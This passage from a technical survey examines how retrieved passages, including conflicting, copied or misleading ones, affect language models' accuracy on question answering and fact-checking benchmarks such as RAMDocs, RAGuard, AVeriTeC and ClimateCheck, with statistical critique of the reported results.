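| RAMDocs | None | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| | All | 32.6 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| FaithEval | None | 26.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| | All | 27.3 | 38.5 | 21.0 |

On RAMDocs, models scored far higher with conflicting passages than with none. This comparison favors retrieval, however, because a model without passages tends to give only one of the valid answers, which the scoring rule marks wrong. FaithEval is the fairer test because each question has one answer. On FaithEval, retrieval lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 10 points, made almost no difference to Llama's and raised Qwen's by 12 points. Some of GPT-4o-mini's loss may come from answers that reported both the true and the altered fact, which the scoring rule also marks wrong.

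The researchers improved on all of these scores with a system in which separate copies of the model each read one passage and then debate, before a further step combines their answers. On RAMDocs it still scored only 34.4% with Llama, 26.4% with Qwen and 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses RAMDocs with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to test a different skill, removing contradictory snippets. When asked to judge a whole set of snippets directly, models tended to remove too many, including useful ones.

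### What decides which passage the model follows

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, were among the first to study models that read many passages at once, up to a hundred. In their best-performing settings, the models relied mostly on the passages, though how much they did so depended heavily on the quality of the search. Contradictions among the passages barely changed the models' confidence. For example, a model that read five passages giving 1931 and five giving 1947 would be almost as sure of its answer as one that read ten giving 1931. The researchers argued that a model should avoid presenting a single answer when its sources conflict.

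**The number of passages supporting each answer strongly affects the model's response.** Xie and colleagues found this in the confirmation bias experiments described earlier, but one side in those experiments always matched the model's own answer. Wang and colleagues varied the number of passages separately from the model's own knowledge. They took 200 questions with two valid answers, kept one passage for the first answer and raised the number for the second from one to three. Llama 3.3's score fell by up to 8%, because it increasingly left out the answer with less support. When they instead gave each valid answer one passage and added up to three passages supporting the same false answer, the score fell by 46%.

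**The order of the passages affects some models' answers.** Llama 2 7B, for instance, was far more likely to keep its own answer when the passage supporting that answer came second. Operators can easily overlook this effect because the search system sets the order, but a small change in its ranking can change the answer.

**Models tend to side with a passage that matches what they already know.** Liu and colleagues found indirect signs of this confirmation bias in real search results. When the results conflicted, their GPT model did reasonably well on "Who" questions and much worse on questions about times and places. They suggest that the names of well-known people appear often enough in training text for the model to recognise the right one, while particular dates and places appear less often.

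**Models prefer passages that closely match the question.** Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using disputed yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they collected web pages arguing for each side. They showed a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, asked it to answer the question, and repeated this for every pairing in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer matched the passage's.

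The researchers then looked for features that predicted the win rate. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not, but similarity between the passage and the question, measured with embeddings, was a strong predictor for every model except GPT-4. To test for cause and effect, they edited the "yes" passages and compared the results with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone had no effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although that sentence adds no evidence.

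These results come from models released in 2023. The models saw only the text of each page, without the web address or date that people use to judge credibility, and were instructed to use nothing else. A model that could see that one page came from a medical regulator and the other from a supplement shop might have chosen differently. But discarding less trusted sites may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they kept only results from trusted sources.

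Asking a model which passages it finds persuasive does not reveal its preferences either. Wan and colleagues had models rate single passages from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little relation to the win rates.

### When the majority is one source, copied

People also tend to go with the majority. When the annotators in the study of Google results explained how they had chosen between conflicting answers, their most common reason was that most of the results supported one of them. Trust in the source and their own common sense came next, and few chose by date. The researchers also tried telling models to take a majority vote. On about 200 questions with conflicting results, Claude 3 Sonnet then got four more right and Phi-3 five more, but GPT-4o-mini got four fewer. There was often no majority to follow, since at least half of the results supported one answer in only 29% of these questions.

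Counting the passages that support each answer is reasonable if the sources are independent. Suppose a search on the Harrow Point lamp returns an engineer's log that dates the lamp to 1931 and three travel websites that date it to 1947. Logs like this one are right 90% of the time, and travel websites 70%. Suppose also that 1931 and 1947 are the only possible dates and are equally likely before anyone reads the passages.

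Suppose three websites, each right 70% of the time, give the year as 1947, and a log that is right 90% of the time gives 1931. If each website did its own research, together they multiply the odds of 1947 by (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7. The log multiplies the odds of 1931 by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the two years were equally likely to begin with, the odds are now 12.7 to 9 in favour of 1947. That is a probability of 59%, even though each website is less reliable than the log.

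If two of the websites copied the date from the third, they add no evidence, because they would have repeated whatever date it gave. The odds become 2.33 to 9, and the probability of 1947 drops to 21%. The prompt can look the same whether or not the websites copied, so a model that counts passages will give the less likely date when they did. The error grows with the number of copies. A system that treated ten copies as ten independent sources would put the probability of 1947 at 99.8%, when it is still 21%.

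The difference is larger when more dates are possible. If a careless website could have given any of twenty wrong years, three independent websites would almost never give the same wrong one, so their agreement on 1947 would make that date almost certain. If two of them copied the third, the probability that 1947 is correct would still be only about one in five. Agreement on an exact detail therefore means either that the detail is true or that the sources share an origin, and counting passages does not show which.

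The test in which Wang and colleagues added up to three passages supporting the same false answer resembles the second case, since all of the false passages had the same origin. This also happens on the web, where sites reprint news-agency stories and copy from Wikipedia. Removing identical passages would not solve the problem, because a website that rewrites the sentence about 1947 in its own words would still count as a separate source.

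Some systems score sources on more than agreement. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rate each passage for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and warns that rating consistency may favour an incorrect majority. On 200 factual conflicts that people had judged, the system chose the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. Leaving out consistency lowered its accuracy by only about 2%, while authority and recency mattered most. Such a system would favour the engineer's log if the retrieved passage showed where the date came from.

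## What did the RAGuard fact-checking benchmark find?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers wrote or altered the false passages themselves. RAGuard instead uses posts that people wrote on Reddit, a discussion site. Zeng and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. All eight models they tested did worse with retrieval than without it ("zero-shot"), though it is harder to say how much worse, and why.

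### Claims, documents and labels

RAGuard has 2,648 claims that US presidential candidates made between 2000 and 2024. The researchers took them from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and recorded each verdict as true or false. They also collected 16,331 Reddit documents, about six for each claim.

RAGuard labels each document by its effect on GPT-4's verdict. A document is "supporting" if it led GPT-4 to PolitiFact's verdict, "misleading" if it led GPT-4 to the opposite verdict, and "unrelated" if it did not settle the claim. A supporting document can therefore be evidence against the claim. For example, PolitiFact rated as false the claim that America is one of the highest-taxed nations in the world, and the claim's two supporting documents led GPT-4 to the same verdict.

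The comparison with no retrieval is fairer than many such comparisons because the prompt warns the model that the context may be wrong, and the model chooses between true and false in every condition.

### Results with ordinary retrieval

Zeng and colleagues asked each model to judge each claim with no documents, then with the top search result, then with the top five. In a harsher test, they supplied only misleading documents.

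| What the model read | Claims with a misleading document in the prompt | Result for the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | None | The no-retrieval baseline |
| The top document | 21.3% | All eight below the baseline |
| The top five documents | 44.8% | All eight below the baseline |
| Misleading documents only | All | All eight under 50% |

When models were given only misleading documents, accuracy fell by an average of 46.5% relative to the baseline without retrieval. At that rate, a model that was right 70% of the time on its own would be right about 37% of the time.

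Five documents can do more harm than one because they are more likely to include a misleading one. By the same reasoning as for the break-even share, retrieval with one document hurts only if the average loss on claims with a misleading document is more than 3.7 times the average gain on the rest. With five documents, the loss only has to be more than 1.2 times the gain. Every model did worse with even one document than with no retrieval, so the misleading documents were very harmful, the others did almost no good, or both.

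Doubling the share of claims with a misleading document need not double the harm, because retrieving five documents also brings in more supporting ones. Misleading documents also tend to cluster on the same claims. If each of the five documents were misleading 21.3% of the time, independently of the others, 70% of claims would have at least one misleading document, but only 44.8% do. Lower-ranked documents may also be misleading less often than the top one.

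### Whether the smaller losses are real

Several of the losses with ordinary retrieval are only about one point, which is about the size of the sampling error in a single score. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* claims is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.95 points for an accuracy of 60% on 2,648 claims.

A better test uses only the claims where retrieval changed the result. If retrieval changes a share *d* of the results on *n* claims, in either direction, and the net change is small, the standard error of the difference is about √(*d*/*n*). A one-point loss reaches two standard errors only if retrieval changed fewer than about 7% of the results.

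The actual share is probably higher. Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, gave 13 newer models one RAGuard document at a time and found that a document changed whether the verdict was right in 16.8% to 51.5% of cases, depending on the model. On the full benchmark, those rates would give standard errors of 0.8 to 1.4 points for the change in accuracy. Ordinary retrieval would change fewer verdicts, because Zhou used claims with an unusually large number of supporting and misleading documents. But it would have to change far fewer for a one-point loss to be distinguishable from chance.

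The stronger evidence is that all 16 scores, two for each model, fell below the baseline. If each score were equally likely to land above or below it, the probability of this would be 1 in 65,536. But the scores are not independent, because each model's two scores share one baseline, which might have been high by luck. Counting each model once gives 1 in 256, and even that is too small, because all eight models judged the same claims and a few unlucky search results could have hurt them all. So these documents probably lower accuracy on average, but for the models that lost about a point, there is little evidence of anything beyond retrieval not helping.

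### What the misleading label measures

The losses when models see only misleading documents are much too large to be sampling error. But Zeng and colleagues chose those documents based on GPT-4's failures, so the results show how models behave on the worst part of the collection and cannot be used to estimate how much harm an ordinary search does.

If GPT-4's mistakes were peculiar to GPT-4, other models would do about as well on documents chosen this way as on any others. All eight scored below 50%, so they must share many of its mistakes. The researchers also checked the labels against two other models and found agreement of 0.79 with one and 0.65 with the other. This suggests the labels don't just reflect the quirks of one model, although at 0.65 a different labelling model would have produced a noticeably different misleading set. The agreement does not show that the documents would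 mislead a person, because language models can misread the same document in the same way even when it isn't misleading.

The published data suggest such a habit. The dataset's Hugging Face page, under the account UCSC-IRKM, shows the labels for the first 100 claims in alphabetical order. PolitiFact rated 67 of them true and 33 false.

| Claims | Supporting documents | Misleading documents | Unrelated documents |
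|---|---|---|---|
| 67 true claims | 42 | 81 | 311 |
| 33 false claims | 54 | 4 | 136 |

RAGuard labels a document misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, and supporting if GPT-4 gave the right one. Of the 85 misleading documents, 81 belong to true claims. GPT-4 answered "false" after 135 of the 181 documents that led it to a verdict (75%), although only 58 of the 181 belonged to false claims. It was right after 93% of the documents on false claims and 34% of those on true claims.

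One explanation is that Reddit users mostly write about politicians' claims in order to attack them. Another is that GPT-4 labels a claim false whenever a document disputes any part of it. The first 100 claims are not a random sample, and many of them begin with a number, but alphabetical order seems unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern.

A model could score far below 50% on the misleading set simply because reading critical posts makes it more likely to answer "false". Among the first 100 claims, 38 have at least one misleading document, and 34 of those are true, so a program that always answered "false" would score only 11% on them. Retrieval would still be causing harm, since users would get wrong verdicts on true claims. But this fault differs from accepting false statements and might need a different fix, such as requiring stronger evidence before the model rejects a claim. Separate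 accuracy figures for true and false claims, with and without documents, would show which fault is more common.

The 46.5% fall measures the effect of the documents only if the score without documents comes from the same claims, because a model's accuracy on all 2,648 claims could be quite different from its accuracy on a subset made up almost entirely of true ones.

### Opinions and dates

Zeng and colleagues single out two errors that models make, treating opinion as fact and ignoring dates. The claim "As president, Barack Obama has never visited Israel" shows how the second can happen. PolitiFact rated it true, and it was true until March 2013, when Obama first visited as president. Six Reddit documents accompany the claim, one of them labelled misleading. A post about the 2013 visit would appear to refute the claim. To get the right verdict, a model would have to recognize that the claim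 predates the post and judge the claim as of the day it was made.

RAGuard gives each claim's text, its verdict, and the numbers and labels of its documents, but not the speaker or date, and some claims cannot be judged without them. For example, one claim says that 70 percent of Florida "is in drought today". Another says that 22 veterans kill themselves each day, while a third says 20. PolitiFact rated both veteran claims true because they reflect estimates from different years, but a document giving one figure seems to contradict the other claim. When a model gets such a claim wrong after reading a post from another year, the error is partly due to the missing year in the question.

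Two claims about guns suggest how opinion might do similar damage. PolitiFact rated true the claim that a violent felon can buy a gun over the internet without a background check, and rated false the claim that anybody can buy any weapon online, including machine guns. Of the documents that led GPT-4 to a verdict, seven out of eight on the first claim and all eight on the second led it to answer "false". Posts arguing that online gun sales are well regulated would have this effect. They correctly rebut the exaggerated second claim, but to judge the first, a reader would need to notice that they express a general view and do not address sales between private individuals.

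### Human readers and Corrective RAG

Zeng and colleagues gave 64 items to four people, who consistently outperformed the models. This suggests that the documents do not make the right verdict impossible to reach. However, the sample is small. A score of 70% on 64 items has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the test can detect a large gap between people and models but can't measure it precisely. People also bring their own knowledge. Someone who remembers Obama's trip to Israel, and roughly when the campaign claim was made, has context that the dataset omits.

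The researchers also tested Corrective RAG, a method that grades the retrieved documents before the model uses them. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 50.57% to 37.24%. The grading evidently did not protect the model from these documents, perhaps partly because it selects for relevance, and a critical post about the right claim is highly relevant.

This result is for one model from 2023, and its starting score was barely better than chance, so the model knew little about the claims to begin with. If the whole benchmark has the same mix of verdicts as its first 100 claims, a third of which are false, the final score is close to what a model would get by answering "false" almost every time. The drop may therefore reflect the same lean towards "false" rather than separate misjudgements.

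### Remembered verdicts

PolitiFact publishes its verdicts on the open web, so a model may have seen many of them in training, which would raise its no-retrieval baseline, as described earlier for other benchmarks. Some claims, such as "400 bills have my name on them" and "A poll just came out on my inauguration speech", do not identify the speaker, so a model that judges them correctly without documents has either recognised the quotation or guessed.

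Some evidence suggests that models do not remember verdicts very well. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on political claims and found a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 when they relied only on their own knowledge. Macro F1 combines missed verdicts and false alarms into a score for each verdict category, then averages those scores. A model with a low score could still roughly remember whether a claim was true or false, which is all that RAGuard requires. The finding therefore weakens the objection but does not remove it.

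Even if remembering published verdicts raises the models' baseline, the loss that Zeng and colleagues found is real, because documents made the models give up correct verdicts. But that loss would be less informative about new claims, which have no published verdict to remember and are usually the ones fact-checkers need help with.

### Reddit as the only source

Zeng and colleagues chose Reddit because other benchmarks use either clean documents or artificially injected errors, and both can make RAG systems look more reliable than they are. The Reddit documents contain misinformation and slanted accounts as people actually write them, which is a good answer to the complaint that tests of misleading passages are artificial. But Reddit alone is not a realistic collection for checking what politicians say, since few fact-checkers would use only a discussion site. In the sample of the data,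 447 of the 628 documents were unrelated, and for 43 of the 100 claims no document led GPT-4 to any verdict.

Retrieval can help or hurt depending on the collection searched. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, which covers political claims as RAGuard does, retrieval from a curated set of summaries improved every model substantially, and the improvements were far larger than the differences between models. Those summaries were close to an ideal source because the search reliably found the one that matched the claim, so the study probably overstates the benefit of retrieval as much as RAGuard understates it.

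An ordinary web search lies somewhere between the two. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation behind only five of the 458 sets of search results, though probably few of their questions were about campaign claims. RAGuard is best read as a measure of what happens when a system searches a partisan and mostly uninformative collection. It doesn't estimate how often real systems do that.

### Models released since

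The models Zeng and colleagues tested are now at least a year and a half old, but Zhou tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Zhou selected the 212 claims, 8% of the benchmark, that have at least two supporting documents, one misleading document and one unrelated document. Each model judged each claim alone and then with four such documents, one at a time. For every model, a single Reddit post still changed whether the verdict was right in at least one case in six.

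These changes include corrections as well as new mistakes, and half of the documents were supporting ones, so the figures do not show whether the models did better or worse overall. They do show that one current model mostly keeps its own verdict while another changes it half the time.

Zhou also tested whether models react to documents consistently. For each pair of models, Zhou looked at cases where a document changed both models' results and counted how often it helped both or harmed both. If this agreement reflects lasting traits of the models, the pairs that agree most on one half of the claims should also agree most on the other half. The correlation between the halves was 0.75 on RAGuard, but only 0.14 and 0.35 on two sets of open-ended questions.

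The true-or-false format may explain the difference. When Zhou turned open-ended questions into a choice between two answers, the correlation for misleading passages rose from 0.10 to 0.59, although Zhou calls this evidence only suggestive. A lean towards one verdict would produce the same pattern, since two models that both answer "false" more often after reading a post would gain and lose accuracy on the same claims. Consistent reactions to RAGuard documents therefore need not mean a model has a stable ability to tell good evidence from bad.

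Tests on other claims and documents show more clearly that a leading model can still do worse with retrieval than without it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 81.0% of a small sample from AVeriTeC correctly without evidence and 38.1% with evidence from a simple word-matching search.

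## Does evidence lower accuracy on other fact-checking benchmarks?

On benchmarks other than RAGuard, evidence chosen by human annotators usually raises accuracy. Evidence from a search has raised some models' scores by dozens of points and lowered others' by about as much. The studies supply different evidence and use different baselines. Most use the no-retrieval baseline, in which the model judges the claim alone. Fact-checking papers call this the claim-only score.

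### Four datasets with a simple search

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested the same models on four datasets. AVeriTeC contains real claims investigated by fact-checking organisations, SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, ClimateCheck has social-media claims about the climate, and ClimateFEVER has climate claims paired with Wikipedia text. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 judged each claim first without evidence and then with documents found by BM25, the word-matching formula described earlier. The last column gives results for Longformer, a small model trained on each dataset's labelled claims without evidence. All figures are percentages of claims judged correctly.

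| Dataset | Random guess | Llama 8B, claim only | Llama 8B, with evidence | Llama 70B, claim only | Llama 70B, with evidence | Longformer, claim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 27.9 | 31.0 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 57.5 |
| SciFact | 33.4 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| ClimateCheck | 34.9 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 53.9 | 34.5 | 61.8 |
| ClimateFEVER | 24.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 24.0 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

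On ClimateCheck, evidence lowered the smaller Llama's accuracy by 24.4 points and the larger one's by 19.4, leaving both no better than random guessing. The top two systems from a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, which run their own searches, scored only 39.7% and 37.0%, while a simple word-count classifier that saw only the claims scored 60.2%.

Retrieval was difficult on ClimateCheck because it required matching slang and hashtags to 394,269 scientific abstracts. BM25's top five results contained only about 6% of the abstracts that annotators marked as relevant. In one of the paper's examples, the search retrieved a document about sea-surface temperature for a post about disappearing ice caps. The model answered that there was not enough information, but the correct verdict was "Supports".

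The prompt probably contributed to such errors. It defined "Supports" as evidence that directly confirms the claim, and "Not Enough Information" as evidence that is insufficient to decide. A model that follows those definitions should choose "Not Enough Information" when the search returns an irrelevant abstract, but its answer counts as wrong if the annotators, who had the right abstract, chose "Supports". The researchers found that overusing "Not Enough Information" was the language models' main error on informal and scientific claims. Some of the loss therefore comes from the needless abstention described earlier, not from models reaching false conclusions.

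Replacing the retrieved documents with gold evidence raised Llama's accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset and the model. Those gains are relative to the scores with retrieved documents, so they do not show that gold evidence beats no evidence. On ClimateCheck, both models apparently scored lower with gold evidence than with the claim alone. Adding the gains of 14 and 15 points to the scores in the table gives about 42% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger one. On the other three datasets, the same sum puts gold evidence at least 18 points above the claim alone. These sums are approximate because the researchers measured the gains against a slightly different word-matching search.

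The paper's ClimateCheck results are also inconsistent. Macro F1 should equal the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, and it does for Llama with evidence on the other three datasets. On ClimateCheck, the larger model's scores for the three verdicts average 0.50, but the paper reports a macro F1 of 0.32. Its claim-only macro F1 was 0.45, so evidence helped if 0.50 is right and hurt if 0.32 is right. For the smaller model, both figures (0.33 and 0.28) are well below the claim-only 0.47, so evidence hurt whichever is right.

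Some of the gains on other datasets came from correcting a bias towards one verdict. On ClimateFEVER, the larger Llama labelled more than 85% of claims as refuted, although annotators had refuted fewer than 20%. That would explain why it did no better than random guessing without evidence, and almost any text that weakened the bias would have raised its score. On AVeriTeC, nearly 60% of the training claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would probably score higher than the smaller Llama did even with evidence.

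### Opposite results on AVeriTeC

Claude Opus 4.8's fall in accuracy from 81.0% to 38.1% on AVeriTeC, reported earlier, came from a sample of 63 claims. The model judged 51 correctly without evidence, 24 with retrieved documents and 55 with gold evidence. On 55 claims from ClimateCheck, it judged 38 correctly without evidence, 33 with retrieved documents and 39 with gold evidence.

Llama 70B gained 6.8 points on AVeriTeC from a similar search, so the search alone cannot explain why Claude lost 43 points. Claude may have taken the definition of "not enough evidence" more literally, but the paper does not break down Claude's errors. Claude also had more accuracy to lose, since it judged 81% of claims correctly without the search.

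A better search can produce a large gain on the same dataset. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o judged 53.2% of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims correctly with no evidence, and InFact, a fact-checking system built on GPT-4o, reached 72.4%. InFact searches the dataset's "knowledge store", which holds about 1,000 web articles for each claim, whereas the searches in the cross-benchmark study had to find the right page among about 33,000 covering all the claims. InFact also has several steps rather than a single prompt, so part of its gain may come from steps other than search.

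The gold evidence in AVeriTeC is also easier to use than search results. *AVeriTeC* (2023), which introduced the dataset, represents evidence as questions and answers written by annotators, and the cross-benchmark study gave models these as the gold text. Even a perfect search would return web pages that the model still had to interpret.

The gap between retrieved and gold evidence is similar for biomedical claims. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), language models scored 0.331 on the claim alone, 0.343 with text retrieved from the medical research database PubMed, and 0.648 with gold evidence. Trained classifiers fell from 0.547 on the claim alone to 0.386 with the PubMed text. As on ClimateCheck, classifiers that saw only the claim beat language models given retrieved evidence.

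### Claims that give away their verdict

A small model can judge 62% of climate claims correctly without evidence, surprisingly far above the 35% that random guessing scores. One explanation is that the wording of the claims gives away the label. Suppose annotators write false claims about the Harrow Point lighthouse by adding "never" or "only" to true sentences. A classifier trained on those claims will learn to associate "never" with "refuted" and will score well without any information about lighthouses.

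To estimate how much models could learn from the claim's text, the cross-benchmark study compared models trained on claims alone with random guessing. The claim-only models' macro F1 was 26.7 points higher on ClimateCheck, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER, 13.7 on AVeriTeC and 6.5 on SciFact. The researchers take the ClimateCheck gain as a sign of strong clues in the wording. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a post that calls global warming fake news is more likely to be false.

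Longformer learned such clues from labelled examples, which Llama and Claude were not given. Their training data may instead have included the verdicts, as with RAGuard's claims, because AVeriTeC's claims come from 50 fact-checking organisations, which generally publish their findings. Claude's 81.0% could therefore reflect knowledge of the facts, memorised verdicts or both.

Clues from a claim's wording and from remembered verdicts both make retrieval look more harmful than it would be on new claims. Suppose a model judges 60% of a benchmark's claims correctly without evidence and 50% with it, so retrieval lowers its accuracy by 10 points. If 15 of the 60 points come from those clues, the model would score 45% without evidence on new claims that lack them. If it still scored 50% with evidence, retrieval would raise its accuracy by 5 points.

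Wrong labels add further uncertainty. The researchers had two Claude models review 40 verdicts that the benchmarks had marked as errors, and both models judged 38% of them to be annotation mistakes or debatable cases. The paper therefore treats differences of less than about 5 points as noise.

### The label for conflicting evidence

AVeriTeC has an extra verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", partly because sources can legitimately interpret the same event differently. Evidence should matter most for this verdict, since a model can't tell from the claim alone whether sources disagree about it.

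In the cross-benchmark study, evidence didn't help models predict the label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picked claims. The best F1 score on this label was 0.22, from a small classifier that saw only the claims. The best system with evidence scored 0.18, and Llama 70B fell from 0.11 on the claim alone to zero with retrieved documents. Part of the problem is that the label covers two different situations, sources that contradict each other and claims that rely on only one side of the evidence. In one example, the annotators chose this label although the evidence they supplied gave only one side. A model that answered "refuted" was marked wrong, but the researchers think the label is probably wrong.

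### Gold evidence in a long prompt

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on claims from HOVER, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER, supplying the gold evidence directly instead of searching for it. They kept only the verdicts "supports" and "refutes". Every model did better with the gold evidence than with the claim alone on all three datasets. The gains were 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS, 1 to 10 on HOVER and 1 to 8 on ClimateFEVER, where models already scored between 72% and 83% without evidence.

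The researchers then inserted the same evidence into a Wikipedia article about llamas. They tested four prompt lengths, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and eleven positions for the evidence. The table shows accuracy on ClimateFEVER when the evidence began 80% of the way through the prompt.

| Model | Claim only | Gold evidence alone | In filler, best length | In filler, worst length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
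| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 80 | 67 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 79 | 44 | 33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79 | 83 | 47 | 33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 82 | 85 | 77 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 84 | 65 | 44 |

At this position, every model scored below its claim-only accuracy at every length, although the prompt contained the evidence that settled the claim. The paper reports that Qwen3 32B stayed above the claim-only level on average at all positions and lengths, but its accuracy fell on ClimateFEVER. Most of the average gain came from FEVEROUS, where gold evidence added 18 points.

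The models' 33% accuracy on a two-way choice is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's recall figures imply that about 70% of the ClimateFEVER claims share one verdict, so a model that always gave the other verdict would score about 30%. The long prompts may have pushed the smaller models towards a single verdict in this way. With no option for "not enough information", a model that overlooked the evidence among the facts about llamas still had to choose a verdict. This may also explain why the effect is so much larger than in *The Powerless Noise*, where unrelated passages did little harm to answers to open questions.

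Few real systems add thousands of words about llamas to a prompt, so the size of these losses is no guide to ordinary use. The results with gold evidence alone are more useful because they show how little even good evidence can help. On ClimateFEVER, Llama 70B scored 83% alone and 84% with gold evidence. If a bad passage lowered its accuracy by only 4 points, the break-even share of good passages would be 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. On FEVEROUS, where gold evidence raised accuracy by 20 points, the same loss would make it 4/(4 + 20), or 17%.

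### Sources of differing credibility

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied claims on which web pages disagree. Their dataset, CONFACT, starts from 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, including 566 from AVeriTeC. The researchers turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, which form the first part of the dataset. People confirmed the conflict for 287 of these, which form the second part. For example, the BBC contradicted Iran's Mehr News Agency on whether the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French team over remarks by President Macron.

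CONFACT does not report how models do without the pages, so it cannot show whether the conflicting evidence made them worse. The right answer is "no" for 486 of the 611 claims, so a program that always answered "no" would be right on 79.5% of them, and on 82.2% of the smaller part. Three small open models scored lower than this program on the 611 claims. They were right on 71.4% to 78.4% when they read the five most relevant paragraphs and answered directly. GPT-4o mini, asked to reason first, reached 78.2%.

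A majority vote over the paragraphs reached 79.5% to 79.9% accuracy, but it almost always came out as "no". Its macro F1 was about 46, close to the 44 that always answering "no" would score, so macro F1 is the better measure here.

The researchers then told the models about each source, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Where the site had no rating, they could also use a profile written by a language model. The table shows macro F1 on the 611 claims, with the same prompt style across each row.

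| Model and prompt | No source information | Expert ratings | Ratings and generated profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | 66.1 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 68.5 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B, direct answer | 70.8 | 73.1 | 73.5 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | 71.5 | 73.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2, reasoning first | 67.7 | 67.8 | 68.7 |

Source information helped a little in most of the reported results. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain in macro F1 for Llama, but the gain is at most 3.2 points when the prompt style stays the same. Ranking the paragraphs by credibility did worse than ignoring credibility, lowering Llama's score from 66.1 to between 62.8 and 65.5. They explain that a credible page may not contain the relevant fact, and that removing unreliable pages can also remove useful evidence.

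People also found these claims hard. Four language researchers judged ten claims each and often answered "unsure". Their accuracy was 49.5%, and expert ratings of the sources raised it only to 50.3%. The test used only 20 claims, but it suggests that some of these disagreements are hard to settle from the pages alone.

### Searching the web for a published verdict

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* covers 15 models and 6,137 claims checked by PolitiFact. Models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on fire", or answer "Not enough information". This is much harder than choosing between true and false, though the prompt also told them who had made each claim. The table gives macro F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the four models tested with web search, each beside its counterpart without search.

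| Model | No retrieval | Web search | Curated summaries, no web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The paper describes the gains from web search as moderate, but this is an average of two large gains and two small losses. The Gemini models may have barely used the web, since Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a page for only 14 claims and Flash Thinking cited none. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its replies, so much of its improvement may have come from finding a published answer, which would not exist for a new claim.

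The curated summaries test this kind of lookup even more directly, because the task was mainly to recognise the matching summary and copy its verdict. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise PolitiFact's articles and added the official verdict to the end of each summary. The search placed the summary for the right claim among the top six results 98% of the time. Giving the models the retrieved summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233% across the models and settings tested. The percentage is so large partly because the starting scores were low. For example, GPT-4o's rise from 0.26 to 0.90 is an increase of about 240%.

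A system that always copied the verdict from the right summary when it was available would have been about 98% accurate, whereas GPT-4o reached 86%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, reached only 41% with six summaries. When the search missed the right summary, models were poor at detecting that the information was missing. The study therefore shows that models can use a reliable archive of earlier fact-checks, but not that they can judge a new claim by reasoning from evidence. Such an archive is still valuable because people often repeat old claims.

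### Short factual claims

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can check claims from their own knowledge. They also ran a version with retrieval, in which the model first read the top five snippets from a Google search. The score is ROC-AUC, the probability (as a percentage) that the method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 50. The table lists the nine datasets in order of how well Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did without retrieval.

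| Claims | Phi-4-mini alone | Phi-4-mini with search | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Llama 3.1 8B with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Fact, in 25 languages | 51 | 73 | 51.9 | 73.3 |
| AVeriTeC, true or false claims only | 53 | 72 | 62.9 | 74.4 |
| UHead, from AI texts on well-known subjects | 60 | 71 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| PopQA answers, rewritten as claims | 63 | 78 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
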